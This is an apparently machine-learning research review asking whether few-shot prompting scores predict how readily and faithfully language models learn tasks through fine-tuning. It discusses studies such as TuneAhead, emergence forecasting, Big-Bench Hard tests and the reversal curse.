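The few-shot score on retrieval tasks predicts closed-book fine-tuning results far better than the closed-book few-shot score does (70.4% against 46.7%). It also predicts commonsense fine-tuning results better than the commonsense few-shot score does. The retrieval score therefore seems to measure something about a model's general quality. If a few-shot score mainly measured how easily a model learns that particular task, the score on the matching task should have been the best predictor.

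The learning rate used in training may explain much of that general quality. Zeng and colleagues used five learning rates, and 14 of the 50 variants had one of the two highest. Thirteen of these 14 scored above all 36 other variants on the retrieval few-shot test, and all 14 did well on retrieval tasks after fine-tuning. In a recount from the published scores, the retrieval few-shot score predicts the better model in about 93% of the 504 pairs where only one variant had a high learning rate, but in about 63% of the other 721 pairs.

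The learning rate also helps explain why the closed-book few-shot score did worse than chance. The same 13 variants scored between 18.9% and 19.6% on the closed-book prompts, slightly below 25 of the 36 variants with lower learning rates. But after fine-tuning they did slightly better, scoring between 37.8% and 39.1%, compared with 34.9% to 38.3% for the other 36.

Very low few-shot scores were no more reliable, since a model could fail the few-shot test and still fine-tune well. One variant, trained on a mix of web text and code, answered only 1.2% of closed-book questions correctly in the few-shot test but reached 37.7% after fine-tuning, well within the normal range. Another scored 0.1% in the few-shot test and 0.2% after fine-tuning, but that result may be an error in the data, since this variant did well on the other two task groups.

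Each few-shot score in the table predicts its own task group slightly better than it predicts the other two, by about 4 points on average. For example, the closed-book score is right 46.7% of the time on closed-book tasks and 43.7% and 44.7% on the others. This hints that the scores contain some task-specific information, because a variant's general strength should help it on all three groups and so can't easily explain the pattern. But 4 points could be chance, because all 1,225 pairs come from the same 50 variants, and two of those variants have exactly the same scores as two others.

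These data provide little evidence about whether few-shot scores predict how tasks rank within one model after fine-tuning. In every variant, the commonsense score is the highest and the closed-book score the lowest, both before and after fine-tuning, so the rank correlation across the three groups is always 1. However, almost any learner's scores would fall in this order, since choosing between a few answers is easier than producing one, and working from a relevant document is easier than working from memory.

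### Combining several scores

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to combine all five scores. For each pair of models, it received 20 inputs: the two models' values on each score, and the difference and product of those values. They trained the classifier on pairs drawn from 30 variants, tested it on pairs drawn from the other 20, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Its accuracy was 75.3% on commonsense tasks, 72.7% on retrieval tasks and 75.3% on closed-book tasks. With the retrieval few-shot score alone, accuracy on the same splits was 68.7%, 72.4% and 68.3%.

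The combination still gets about one pair in four wrong. Classifiers trained on one task group's results were right 71% to 73% of the time on the other groups, which again suggests that they mostly detect general quality.

Most of the mistakes involve models with similar fine-tuned scores. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs of models into five equal groups by the difference in fine-tuned score. Accuracy was near 50% for the closest pairs and about 90% for the pairs furthest apart. On retrieval tasks, all 50 fine-tuned scores lie between 46.6% and 49.0%, so the closest pairs differ by a small fraction of a point, and a rerun might well reverse their order.

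A developer can still use such a classifier to make a shortlist. In a ranking test, the best variant for each task group was always among the classifier's top seven or eight. If few-shot prompts and perplexity can rule out most of the candidates, the developer only has to fine-tune the rest.

### When training changes the order of models

Few-shot scores can be more misleading when the models differ in more than their pretraining. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) compares base models with versions trained to follow instructions, on tasks that involve labeling parts of a text, such as the names in a sentence. The instruction-trained versions did best with prompting alone. After fine-tuning with worked examples in each training prompt, the base versions did better in 96 of 160 comparisons. Instruction training had apparently made the models better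 at using a prompt without making them better starting points for this kind of fine-tuning.

In *A Large-Scale Chinese Knowledge Graph-Text Alignment Dataset for Benchmarking Knowledge-Grounded LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between eight models, and some of the weaker ones gained the most. A low score before training therefore did not always mean that a model would learn badly, since some low-scoring models had more left to learn.

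One explanation is that a score before training combines a model's general strength with its familiarity with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings can vary substantially between related tasks, but agree much better when every model is trained on the task before testing. If training removes differences in familiarity, scores after fine-tuning mostly reflect general strength. The effect of familiarity would have to show up earlier, in how many examples each model needed to catch up, but Zeng and colleagues recorded only the final scores.

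### Forecasting from the data and a short trial run

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more than 1,300 times with different training data and settings but the same task. They made different versions of public instruction datasets by varying the size from 500 to 25,000 examples, selecting certain subjects and corrupting up to 20% of the labels. Each run used LoRA with one of several learning rates and batch sizes. They aimed to predict the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

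The TuneAhead method uses 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, how repetitive it is and how well the original model predicts its text. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps and include how fast the loss falls and how consistent the gradients are. A set of decision trees then turns these features into a predicted score.

On 370 runs kept for testing, the typical error (the root mean square) was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points of the true score. The alternatives did worse:

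| Basis of the prediction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| All 24 features | 1.47 |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 |
| How fast the loss falls in the trial run | 3.33 |
| The ten trial-run features only | 3.38 |
| The 14 dataset features only | 3.50 |
| The original model's perplexity on the data | 6.58 |
| Extending the trial run's loss curve | 7.43 |

The two most influential features, both from the trial run, were how steady the loss was and how little it rises when the weights change slightly (flatness). The next two were the share of examples in the data unlike the rest and the share of near-duplicates, both of which predicted poor results.

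None of the features or alternatives is a few-shot score, so the experiments don't show whether one would help. The closest is the original model's perplexity on the data, which also requires no training, but its error was more than four times that of the full method. Perplexity measures how surprising the data are to the model, not how much the model improves after seeing examples. Luo and colleagues could test in-context learning directly by putting samples of each dataset in the prompt, measuring the improvement on further examples and adding the result as a 25th feature. If the error fell, the few-shot test would contain information that the trial run lacks. The trial run takes only about 4% of the compute of a full run, so a few-shot test would need to add accuracy or use even less compute.

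TuneAhead also predicts something different from fine-tuning readiness, because the training data teach a model to follow instructions, while MMLU mostly tests what it knows. Only 44% of the test runs ended above 50% accuracy, and one run that Luo and colleagues examined ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. After they lowered its learning rate, adjusted the optimizer and removed duplicates and outliers, the score rose to 48.7%. The method therefore probably predicts, in large part, whether training damages the model. An unsteady loss is an obvious sign of such damage, but it may be of little help in predicting which of two tasks a model will learn faster when training is stable on both.

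The forecasts also need many earlier runs to learn from. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, the typical error was 5.02 points, and with 450 runs on the smaller Qwen2-0.5B it was 3.75. Luo and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and don't claim that one predictor works for all. The learning rates in their results tables differ from those in their description of the experiments by about a factor of ten, so the exact conditions are unclear.

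### Using fine-tuning to predict success in the prompt

On some tasks, models given a few examples in the prompt score near chance until pretraining has progressed far enough, then start to improve. In an earlier experiment, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether fine-tuning could predict few-shot success, rather than the reverse. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they tested whether fine-tuning a model that still fails could reveal when a stronger one would succeed with a few examples in its prompt.

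They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss *L*, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Performance on a task stays flat until the loss drops below a threshold *E*, then rises:

performance = *A* max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Fine-tuning moves the threshold to a higher loss, so weaker models can do the task, and more training examples move it further. For *D* examples, Snell and colleagues describe the threshold by

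*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are fitted separately for each task. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on datasets of different sizes, fitted the curve, and extended it down to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. In effect, they treated the prompt as a very small fine-tuning set.

They checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats per token of the true one, a difference of about 10% in the typical probability of a token. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how early the forecast could work. It worked for models that needed 4.3 times as much pretraining compute on MMLU and 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but only 2.3 times as much for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9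 times as much for commonsense questions.

For APPS, a harder programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters. They based this on models that almost always failed when prompted, and no LLaMA 2 model that large exists to check the prediction. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out abilities the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would eventually produce.

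The successful forecasts show that, on a single task, a smooth curve across checkpoints can connect prompting and fine-tuning. Tasks may still rank differently under the two methods, because the curves for different tasks can cross. Suppose the loss threshold for improvement is 1.80 + 0.05 log₁₀ *D* for Task A and 1.70 + 0.15 log₁₀ *D* for Task B, where *D* is the number of examples. With 5 examples in the prompt, the thresholds are about 1.83 and 1.80, so as pretraining lowers the loss, models succeed at Task A slightly earlier. But a checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 needs 10,000 fine-tuning examples to start improving on Task A and only 100 on Task B.

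For that checkpoint, few-shot scores would be near chance on both tasks and so could not be used to rank them, even though one needs a hundred times more training data. Scores for the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were similarly uninformative on all four real tasks. A developer with such a checkpoint would learn more from small fine-tuning runs than from prompts. One could use Snell and colleagues' fitted curves to check whether the real tasks cross in this way, but with only four tasks, even identical rankings would occur by chance 1 time in 24.

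## Tests across tasks within one model

Testing the prediction requires one model and many tasks, which ideally differ in how familiar they are to the model but not in format or number of possible answers. Confavreux and colleagues built such a set of tasks from a single geometric problem.

### One line at different angles

The model is given two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and must label the pair "Baz" or "Rud", which give no hint of the rule. If we plot the first number across and the second number up, a straight line separates the two classes, and rotating the line produces a new task. The label depends only on the second number at 0°, only on the first at 90°, and on which is larger at 45°. At 30°, with the line through the middle of the plot, it depends on whether the second number exceeds about 0.58 times the first plus 21, a rule that is unlikely to be familiar from ordinary text.

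Confavreux and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B up to 200 examples of each class in its prompt, or fine-tuned a fresh copy on the same examples in the same order. They then tested the model on all 10,000 possible pairs. In the run they show in most detail, at 30°, accuracy rose at a similar speed with both methods. When they varied the angle, both methods did best at 0°, 45° and 90°, as the prediction requires.

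They attribute the easy angles to two biases in the prompted model. It tended to give a new pair the same label as an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers, which works well when only one number matters. It also tended to compare the two numbers. When they fitted a straight line to the model's answers, the line was too steep for the 30° task and too shallow for the 60° task, so both were shifted toward 45°. This shift was smaller in fine-tuned models. Predicting from the prompted model's behavior would therefore have identified the right easy tasks but overestimated how far training would shift answers toward the familiar comparison of the two numbers.

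The sample is small, though. If each method worked better at a random three of the five angles mentioned here, the two sets of three would match one time in ten. Some angles may also be easier for reasons unrelated to Llama. A rule about one number is simpler to state than a rule about two, so many other learners would probably also do better at 0° and 90°.

The diagonal is more informative. The 135° line mirrors the 45° line, but its rule is whether the two numbers add up to more than 99. A learner that knew only the size of each number should find neither task easier. If a model learns the 45° task faster with both methods, the advantage probably comes from pretraining.

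Qwen3 8B and two Gemma 3 models showed the same biases, although several of the newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama. The prompting results therefore reflect something these models share, perhaps because they were trained on similar text. They would be stronger evidence that in-context learnability predicts fine-tuning if two models differed in which tasks they learned easily from a prompt and fine-tuning showed the same difference.

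A badly arranged prompt can also make an easy task look unlearnable in context. When the examples alternated strictly between the classes, the prompted model gave every new pair the next label in the pattern, even if the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label. This happened with all ten sets of examples that Confavreux and colleagues tried. The model had picked up a rule that fitted the examples perfectly but depended only on their order. Alternating the labels is a natural way to balance a prompt, so an experimenter could easily make this mistake. Patterns that took eight labels to repeat had little or no effect, and shuffling the examples avoids the problem.

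The two methods reached similar accuracy but produced different activations. From the middle layers onward, fine-tuning collapsed the activations for all inputs onto two opposite directions, one for each class. With the examples in the prompt, activations continued to vary from pair to pair in every layer. LoRA reduced the collapse but didn't remove it. The same angles can therefore be easy for both methods without the methods solving the task in the same way, and the shared starting weights are a more likely reason for the similarity. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize less well, but their evidence is only correlational.

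### Twenty-three harder tasks

Bornschein and colleagues tested both prompting and fine-tuning on all 23 Big-Bench Hard tasks, which is enough for a meaningful rank correlation. However, they show each task's prompting results only as curves, and their table of scores by task covers only fine-tuning. Readers can still use the table to estimate how high a correlation would have to be to give a developer new information.

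The scores in the table are accuracies averaged over training, so both fast learning and high final accuracy raise them. The scores of Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-2 27B have a rank correlation of 0.80. For both models, multi-step arithmetic is the hardest task, tracking shuffled objects is the second hardest, and working out when someone could have gone somewhere is the easiest. A developer could therefore predict much of how the tasks would rank for the 27B model without testing it. If the 27B model's few-shot scores also had a correlation of 0.80 with its fine-tuning scores, they would predict those scores no better than the 9B model's results do.

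Some of this agreement comes from the scoring, since guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no task and almost never on arithmetic. The two models also belong to the same family. A few-shot test would be most useful where their rankings differ. Evaluating Boolean expressions, for example, ranks 6th of 23 for the 27B model, with 82.8%, but 15th for the 9B model, with 58.2%. If the 27B model is also unusually good at this task when given examples in the prompt, that would be evidence that prompting can detect how well a task suits a particular model.

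Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with worked examples in each training prompt and gave them such examples again at test time. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning for Gemma-2 27B on the three tasks that gained the most and three that gained little or nothing.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With worked examples | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks (which of two statements is sarcastic) | 52.1% | 83.1% | 31.0 |
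| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 67.3% | 91.1% | 23.8 |
| Navigate (does the route return to its start) | 65.3% | 84.8% | 19.5 |
| Word sorting | 62.7% | 65.8% | 3.1 |
| Date understanding | 79.6% | 80.6% | 1.0 |
| Temporal sequences (when someone could have gone somewhere) | 99.7% | 99.2% | −0.5 |

Snarks may be an exception to claim (a), that tasks easy to learn in the prompt are quick to fine-tune. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged barely better than guessing on it, so if Gemma can spot sarcasm from a few examples in the prompt without fine-tuning, Snarks is easy to learn in the prompt but slow to fine-tune. However, the higher score with examples in the prompt also involved changing the weights, and the examples may have helped only because training taught the model to use them. Snarks also had fewer than 80 training examples, so a slow start would affect its average more.

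Another obstacle to forecasting is that fine-tuning improved with more examples, while prompting did not. With 30 examples, Gemma-2 27B averaged 64.6% from prompting and 62.6% after fine-tuning. With all the available examples, usually 150, it averaged 64.2% from prompting and 72.6% after fine-tuning. If that ten-point gain from fine-tuning varied across tasks, a few-shot ranking that matched the fine-tuning results at 30 examples would match them less well at 150.

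A model can also do well on a task from prompting alone because it learned the needed skills in pretraining, which leaves fine-tuning little to add. When Bornschein and colleagues tested translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English, Gemma did slightly worse with fine-tuning than with prompting. They suggest that the model mostly relied on translation skills from pretraining, and that training on a limited number of sentences may have slightly damaged those skills. A high few-shot score would have been a correct sign that the model could do the task, but not that fine-tuning would improve it.

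One experiment changed how likely a task seemed to the model before training. It used a version of Navigate with "yes" and "no" swapped, and added a sentence to the training and test prompts stating that all the answers were reversed. Performance after fine-tuning improved considerably. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a task takes less learning when it starts with a higher probability. But because the test prompts also included the added sentence, the result doesn't show that the sentence helped to store the reversed rule in the weights.

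The clearest evidence from these tests against claim (c), that tasks hard to learn in the prompt are hard to fine-tune, is still Parity-20. Gemma-2 27B failed to learn this task from examples in its prompt but learned it when fine-tuned on fewer examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, got about 20% of the strings right with 100 examples in its prompt and kept improving as the prompt grew. Whether a task is hard to learn in the prompt therefore depends on the model, so a developer can't reuse a list of hard tasks made for a different model.

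### The same grammar in different symbols

In most sets of tasks, familiarity and structure change together. Ghosh and colleagues separated them by pairing two artificial grammars with three alphabets to make six languages. One alphabet consists of numbers, one of Latin letters, and one of tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining. Each grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with sequences of other symbols until only tokens from the alphabet are left. Two languages with the same grammar have the same structure, so any difference in how well a model learns them must come from their alphabets.

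The score measures how reliably a model assigns higher probability to valid strings than to invalid ones made by adding, removing or replacing one token. The comparison is necessary because the probability of invalid strings also rises at first. If the test used valid strings alone, a model that had learned only which symbols to expect, and roughly how many, would appear to be learning the grammar.

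Qwen-2.5-7B did better with fine-tuning than with prompting on all six languages. Changing the symbols affected the results more than changing the grammar, and it affected prompting much more than fine-tuning. Prompting did worst with the rarely seen tokens. A developer who tested a language with those tokens in the prompt might expect it to be hard to train, although fine-tuning works well on it. This difference may be because full fine-tuning can improve the model's representation of a rare token, which no prompt can do.

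This weakens claim (c), but it doesn't show that the two rankings disagree. Fine-tuning results also varied with the symbols, though less, so the languages could still rank in the same order early in training. Later in training, the ceiling problem hides any order. Six languages are also too few for a reliable correlation, especially since they combine only two grammars and three alphabets.

Across 18 models tested on a single language, scores also varied far more in context than after fine-tuning. Newer or larger models were not always better in context. For example, Llama 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have treated the same tokens differently even within a model family. If so, an in-context score depends partly on the experimenter's choice of symbols, and testing with only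 one set of symbols could give a misleading score for the task.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured the loss on each test string under prompting and under fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses. A string's loss is higher when the model gives it a lower probability. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The researchers conclude that the two methods have similar biases while the model has only partly learned the language, and that these biases diverge as it learns more.

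At least some of this pattern has a simpler explanation. With few examples, both versions of the model are still close to the original, so both will assign low probability to the same strings. With many examples, loss varies less between strings, so there is less variation to correlate. Under the grammar rules printed in the paper, a perfect learner's loss per token would differ between strings by only about 5%, so small errors could hide the agreement between two models that had both learned the grammar well.

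### Facts and functions that the prompt failed to convey

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can infer a hidden fact from many training examples that each give only a small clue. One task resembles the city task that Wang and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B. After fine-tuning on a hidden city's distances and directions from known cities, GPT-3.5 had to identify the city without seeing the distances again. It named the right city 56% of the time. It could also choose a typical food from the city's country, which requires connecting the hidden fact to knowledge from pretraining.

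For comparison, the original model answered the same questions with 10, 100 or 200 of the training examples in its prompt. The table shows the prompting results for all five tasks. The number of training examples includes only those relevant to a single question.

| Hidden information | Relevant training examples | Result with up to 200 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a city | about 5,000 | no better than baseline |
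| Bias of a coin | 1,500 | essentially failed |
| Definition of a function | about 5,000 | above baseline, worse than fine-tuning overall |
| Which two functions produced the data | 6,000 | mostly above baseline, worse than fine-tuning |
| Values of eight yes-or-no variables | up to 32,000 | essentially failed |

The baselines estimate how often a model would give the right answer without learning the hidden information. In the last task, each example gives only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the variables' correct values. When it was instead given 200 examples in the prompt, it couldn't even answer new questions of the kind shown in the examples.

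These results contradict claim (c) more broadly than Parity-20 does, because they cover several kinds of task and test whether the model can use what it learned in new ways. Fine-tuning was partly faithful on tasks that were hard in the prompt. But the experiments don't meet the condition that both methods get the same number of examples. Treutlein and colleagues argue that the number of examples in the prompt isn't the problem, since going from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement. This suggests that a few more examples probably wouldn't have helped, but it leaves open how well the model would do with 5,000 examples in the prompt, or whether fine-tuning would succeed with 200.

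In principle, 200 examples contain enough information. Distances from a few well-separated cities can locate another city approximately, even with the up to 200 kilometers of noise that Treutlein and colleagues added. By their calculation, 122 coin flips distinguish a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% reliability. Eight independent odd-or-even statements determine eight variables exactly. The prompted model therefore had most of the information it needed but couldn't use it, which is decoding loss in Chlon and Huang's terms.

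The test may have caused some of that loss, because the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Locating a city from distances takes several steps, which the prompted model has to complete in one pass, whereas fine-tuning spreads the work over many updates. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that allowing written reasoning would be a useful extension. A model might therefore fail a quick in-context test but work out the same task if a developer let it reason first.

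The failures also depend on the model. Treutlein and colleagues mention preliminary experiments, not included in the paper, in which prompting worked better on every task with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. On the city task, prompting GPT-4o also worked better than prompting GPT-3.5, but not as well as fine-tuning could. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about which tasks a current model would fail to learn from its prompt.

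Fine-tuning has not always worked on newer models either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 12B generalized well on the city and function tasks only with single-layer training. Whether these tasks are "hard in the prompt but easy to fine-tune" therefore also depends on the training method.

### When training also follows the prior

The cities that GPT-3.5 learned were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because less prominent ones caused problems. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecise geography is not a good explanation, because the models could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The models apparently settled on the more familiar city despite evidence against it.

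The prompted model failed because it couldn't combine the clues, while fine-tuning succeeded when the clues led to a familiar answer, such as Paris or Tokyo. Because those answers have a high prior, the prompted model's failures don't show that fine-tuning can easily instill tasks with a low prior. A more useful in-context test might give the model clues it can handle, such as distances to a few very close cities, and check whether it answers Ankara or Istanbul. If the prompted model also answers Istanbul, the test has predicted the substitution, even though the original task was too hard for the model to do in context.

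Success varied widely across the 19 simple functions in the function task. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Constants don't have to be small or common, since the model could define *x* + 883 in a separate experiment. Treutlein and colleagues caution that results for individual functions are noisy and might change with another set of runs. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on some questions, including those that applied one function to the output of another. Functions like these would suit a within-model correlation between in-context learning and fine-tuning success, provided the experimenters repeated both measurements often enough.

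Several of the tasks that models failed to learn from examples in the prompt involve parity. Parity-20 and the eight-variable task both do, and XOR and XNOR, which Llama 3.1 8B encoded poorly, are two-digit versions of parity. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so a model that misses even one input does no better than guessing. On many other tasks, a model can get partial credit for partial understanding. Developers should therefore be especially cautious about taking reassurance from a failed few-shot test when the target behavior depends on getting every part of a computation right.

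### Correlations over many tasks

Few studies measure the correlation across many tasks within one model. The closest ones either train the model on a mixture of tasks or base their predictions on something other than a few-shot score.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared pretrained models with versions they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained 90 models in all, and the experiments centered on Llama 2 13B. The training data combined 37 tasks, and the tests covered about 20, some of which were not in the training data. The pretrained models received worked examples in the prompt, while the fine-tuned ones received only the instruction. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks.

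Without examples, Llama 2 13B scored close to random guessing on these tasks, so differences in its zero-shot ability can't account for much of the correlation, though differences in the tasks' general difficulty still could. The correlation also depended on which types of task were in the training data, as expected if training adds something beyond what prompting shows.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that pretraining limits which tasks a model can solve, with or without instruction tuning. The result supports the idea that the same tasks are easy for both methods, but it doesn't measure how readily a model learns each task through fine-tuning. One training run on 37 tasks may mainly teach a model to recognize what an instruction means. It can't show how many examples each task would need by itself, and a correlation between final scores could hide large differences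 in that number. The results can diverge widely when training concentrates on one task, as Parity-20 shows.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) comes closer to the right design. It examines 17 relations, each a type of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. Before fine-tuning, it measures how linear each relation is in the model, which is roughly how well a single linear function maps the representation of a country to that of its capital. It then correlates this with how well the relation generalizes after fine-tuning. The correlations for eight models range from 0.83 to 0.94, averaged over three training runs. With 17 relations, a correlation of about 0.48 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

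These figures are high enough to suggest that something measurable before training can predict how the results of fine-tuning will differ across tasks within one model. They also concern generalization, which matters for claim (b), that fine-tuning is faithful on tasks the model learns easily from a prompt. But linearity is a property of the model's representations, and measuring it requires access to the model's activations. A relation could be linear but hard to learn from a prompt, or the reverse. Adding few-shot scores for the same relations would show whether those scores predict generalization as well as linearity does, and whether they improve the prediction once linearity is known.

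Some evidence also suggests that differences between tasks persist through fine-tuning. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on different data mixtures. Among models with 240 million parameters, mixtures that improved commonsense scores often went with worse scores on other kinds of benchmark, so the models differed in their particular strengths as well as their general ability. The correlations between benchmarks largely remained after fine-tuning. The paper compares different models and does not include few-shot learning curves for each task, but such models would be useful for a stricter test of whether differences in what two models learn well in context reappear when they are fine-tuned.

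A convincing study would need more tasks than any of these experiments used. If someone measured few-shot scores and fine-tuning readiness on all 23 Big-Bench Hard tasks and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.75. Few-shot scores could then be anything from a nearly useless predictor to a good one. With 100 tasks, the interval would narrow to between about 0.35 and 0.65. Luo and colleagues completed enough runs for a single benchmark to suggest that fine-tuning a model on 100 tasks, several times each, is feasible.

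## When the same examples teach different rules in the prompt and in training

A high correlation between few-shot and fine-tuning scores would not settle claim (b), that fine-tuning is faithful on tasks the model learns easily from a prompt. To test this claim, experimenters put the same material into the prompt and into training, then ask the model about something the material implies but doesn't state.

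### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuned language models often can't reverse a fact in this way. The researchers invented celebrities and wrote 30 versions of one fact about each. The name always came first for 30 of the celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on these sentences, then asked it questions in both directions.

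| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, so there was no sign of even partial learning. Changing the training settings or model size didn't help, nor did adding facts about other celebrities stated in both orders. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when Berglund and colleagues put it in the prompt.

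The training objective suggests a reason. If *A* is the name and *B* the description, the loss on a name-first sentence is

−log *p*(*A*) − log *p*(*B* | *A*),

and the reverse question requires *p*(*A* | *B*). By Bayes' rule, this equals *p*(*B* | *A*) *p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*), so the sentence does contain the information. But nothing in training makes the network compute it in that direction. With the sentence in the prompt, the model can find the description in the earlier text and copy the name next to it.

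The reversal curse also affects instructions. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on sentences telling them how to answer particular questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". The models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time when it gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, probably by chance, when it gave the answer first. Both wordings specify the same behavior, so training data can describe a behavior clearly and still fail to instill it.

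### The same invented facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning more systematically. They either put the training set into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on it for 200 to 1,000 steps. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. They then checked which of several candidate answers had the highest probability under the model, without listing the candidates in the prompt. The model scored near chance before either kind of learning, so the material hadn't been in its pretraining data.

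On Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly from the prompt but scored near zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The fine-tuned model always preferred the names it had learned to produce in training, which belonged to other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. In effect, it had learned to follow a description with one of those names. That rule fits the training sentences but gives the wrong answer for every celebrity in the test, so this is a clear case of unfaithful fine-tuning on a task that is easy in the prompt.

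Prompting had a smaller advantage on reversals of comparisons between made-up creatures such as the femp and the glon, perhaps because the words were unfamiliar. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the in-context score fell considerably. A weak in-context result can therefore come from the test's vocabulary, as it did with the rarely seen tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages.

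Syllogisms gave a less extreme result. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to choose the valid conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six statements. Fine-tuning produced some correct inferences, but prompting produced many more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may rely on associations between words. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more probable without any logic, and that conclusion happens to be valid. If "some" replaces "all", the same association leads to an invalid conclusion. A model that followed associations would therefore pass on some forms of syllogism and fail on others, and an average score would hide this pattern.

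The richest dataset is modeled on an encyclopedia and has 110 categories of animals and objects. Their properties and relations come from the real world, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short documents from it and tested the model on rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories. For a held-out category, the documents give only its parent category, and the model has to infer everything else. Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin than on the celebrity data.

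Two of these results favor the prediction. Held-out categories stayed hard for both methods, so a poor score in the prompt correctly predicted a poor result from training. But the prompt may have failed simply because it often lacked the facts the model needed. If the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, a fact that appeared in one document would have been missing seven times out of eight.

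Fine-tuning also recovered some reversals, which it had failed to do on the celebrities. The facts here support one another, so a model trained on "birds include eagles" may reach "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. *Latent learning* (2025) describes checking for this shortcut by taking the wrong answers from the same branch of the category tree, so that they share most of the right answer's associations.

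Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, separated the two kinds of reversal with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a strict reversal, the model can answer only by inverting the trained statement, while in other reversals it can combine several trained facts instead. After the fine-tuned model was trained to reason in writing before answering, it did much better on the second kind but stayed well below in-context performance on strict reversals. Coherent material therefore seems to help by giving the model a second way to reach the answer, which may not exist for the behavior a developer wants to instill.

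Prompting is sometimes less faithful than fine-tuning. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some tests, including syllogisms, with the encyclopedia data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning on that data.

### What a failed reversal shows

A model may fail a reversal question because it lacks the fact or can't retrieve it when asked in that direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking six fine-tuned chat models both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options in the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on questions that give the description and ask for the name.

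| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The first row shows the reversal curse, which largely disappears once the correct name is in the prompt. Across the six models, scores rose from 0.3–3.9% to 65–78%. The second row is odder, because the question runs in the same direction as the training sentences, yet the model answers well without options and barely better than chance when given four.

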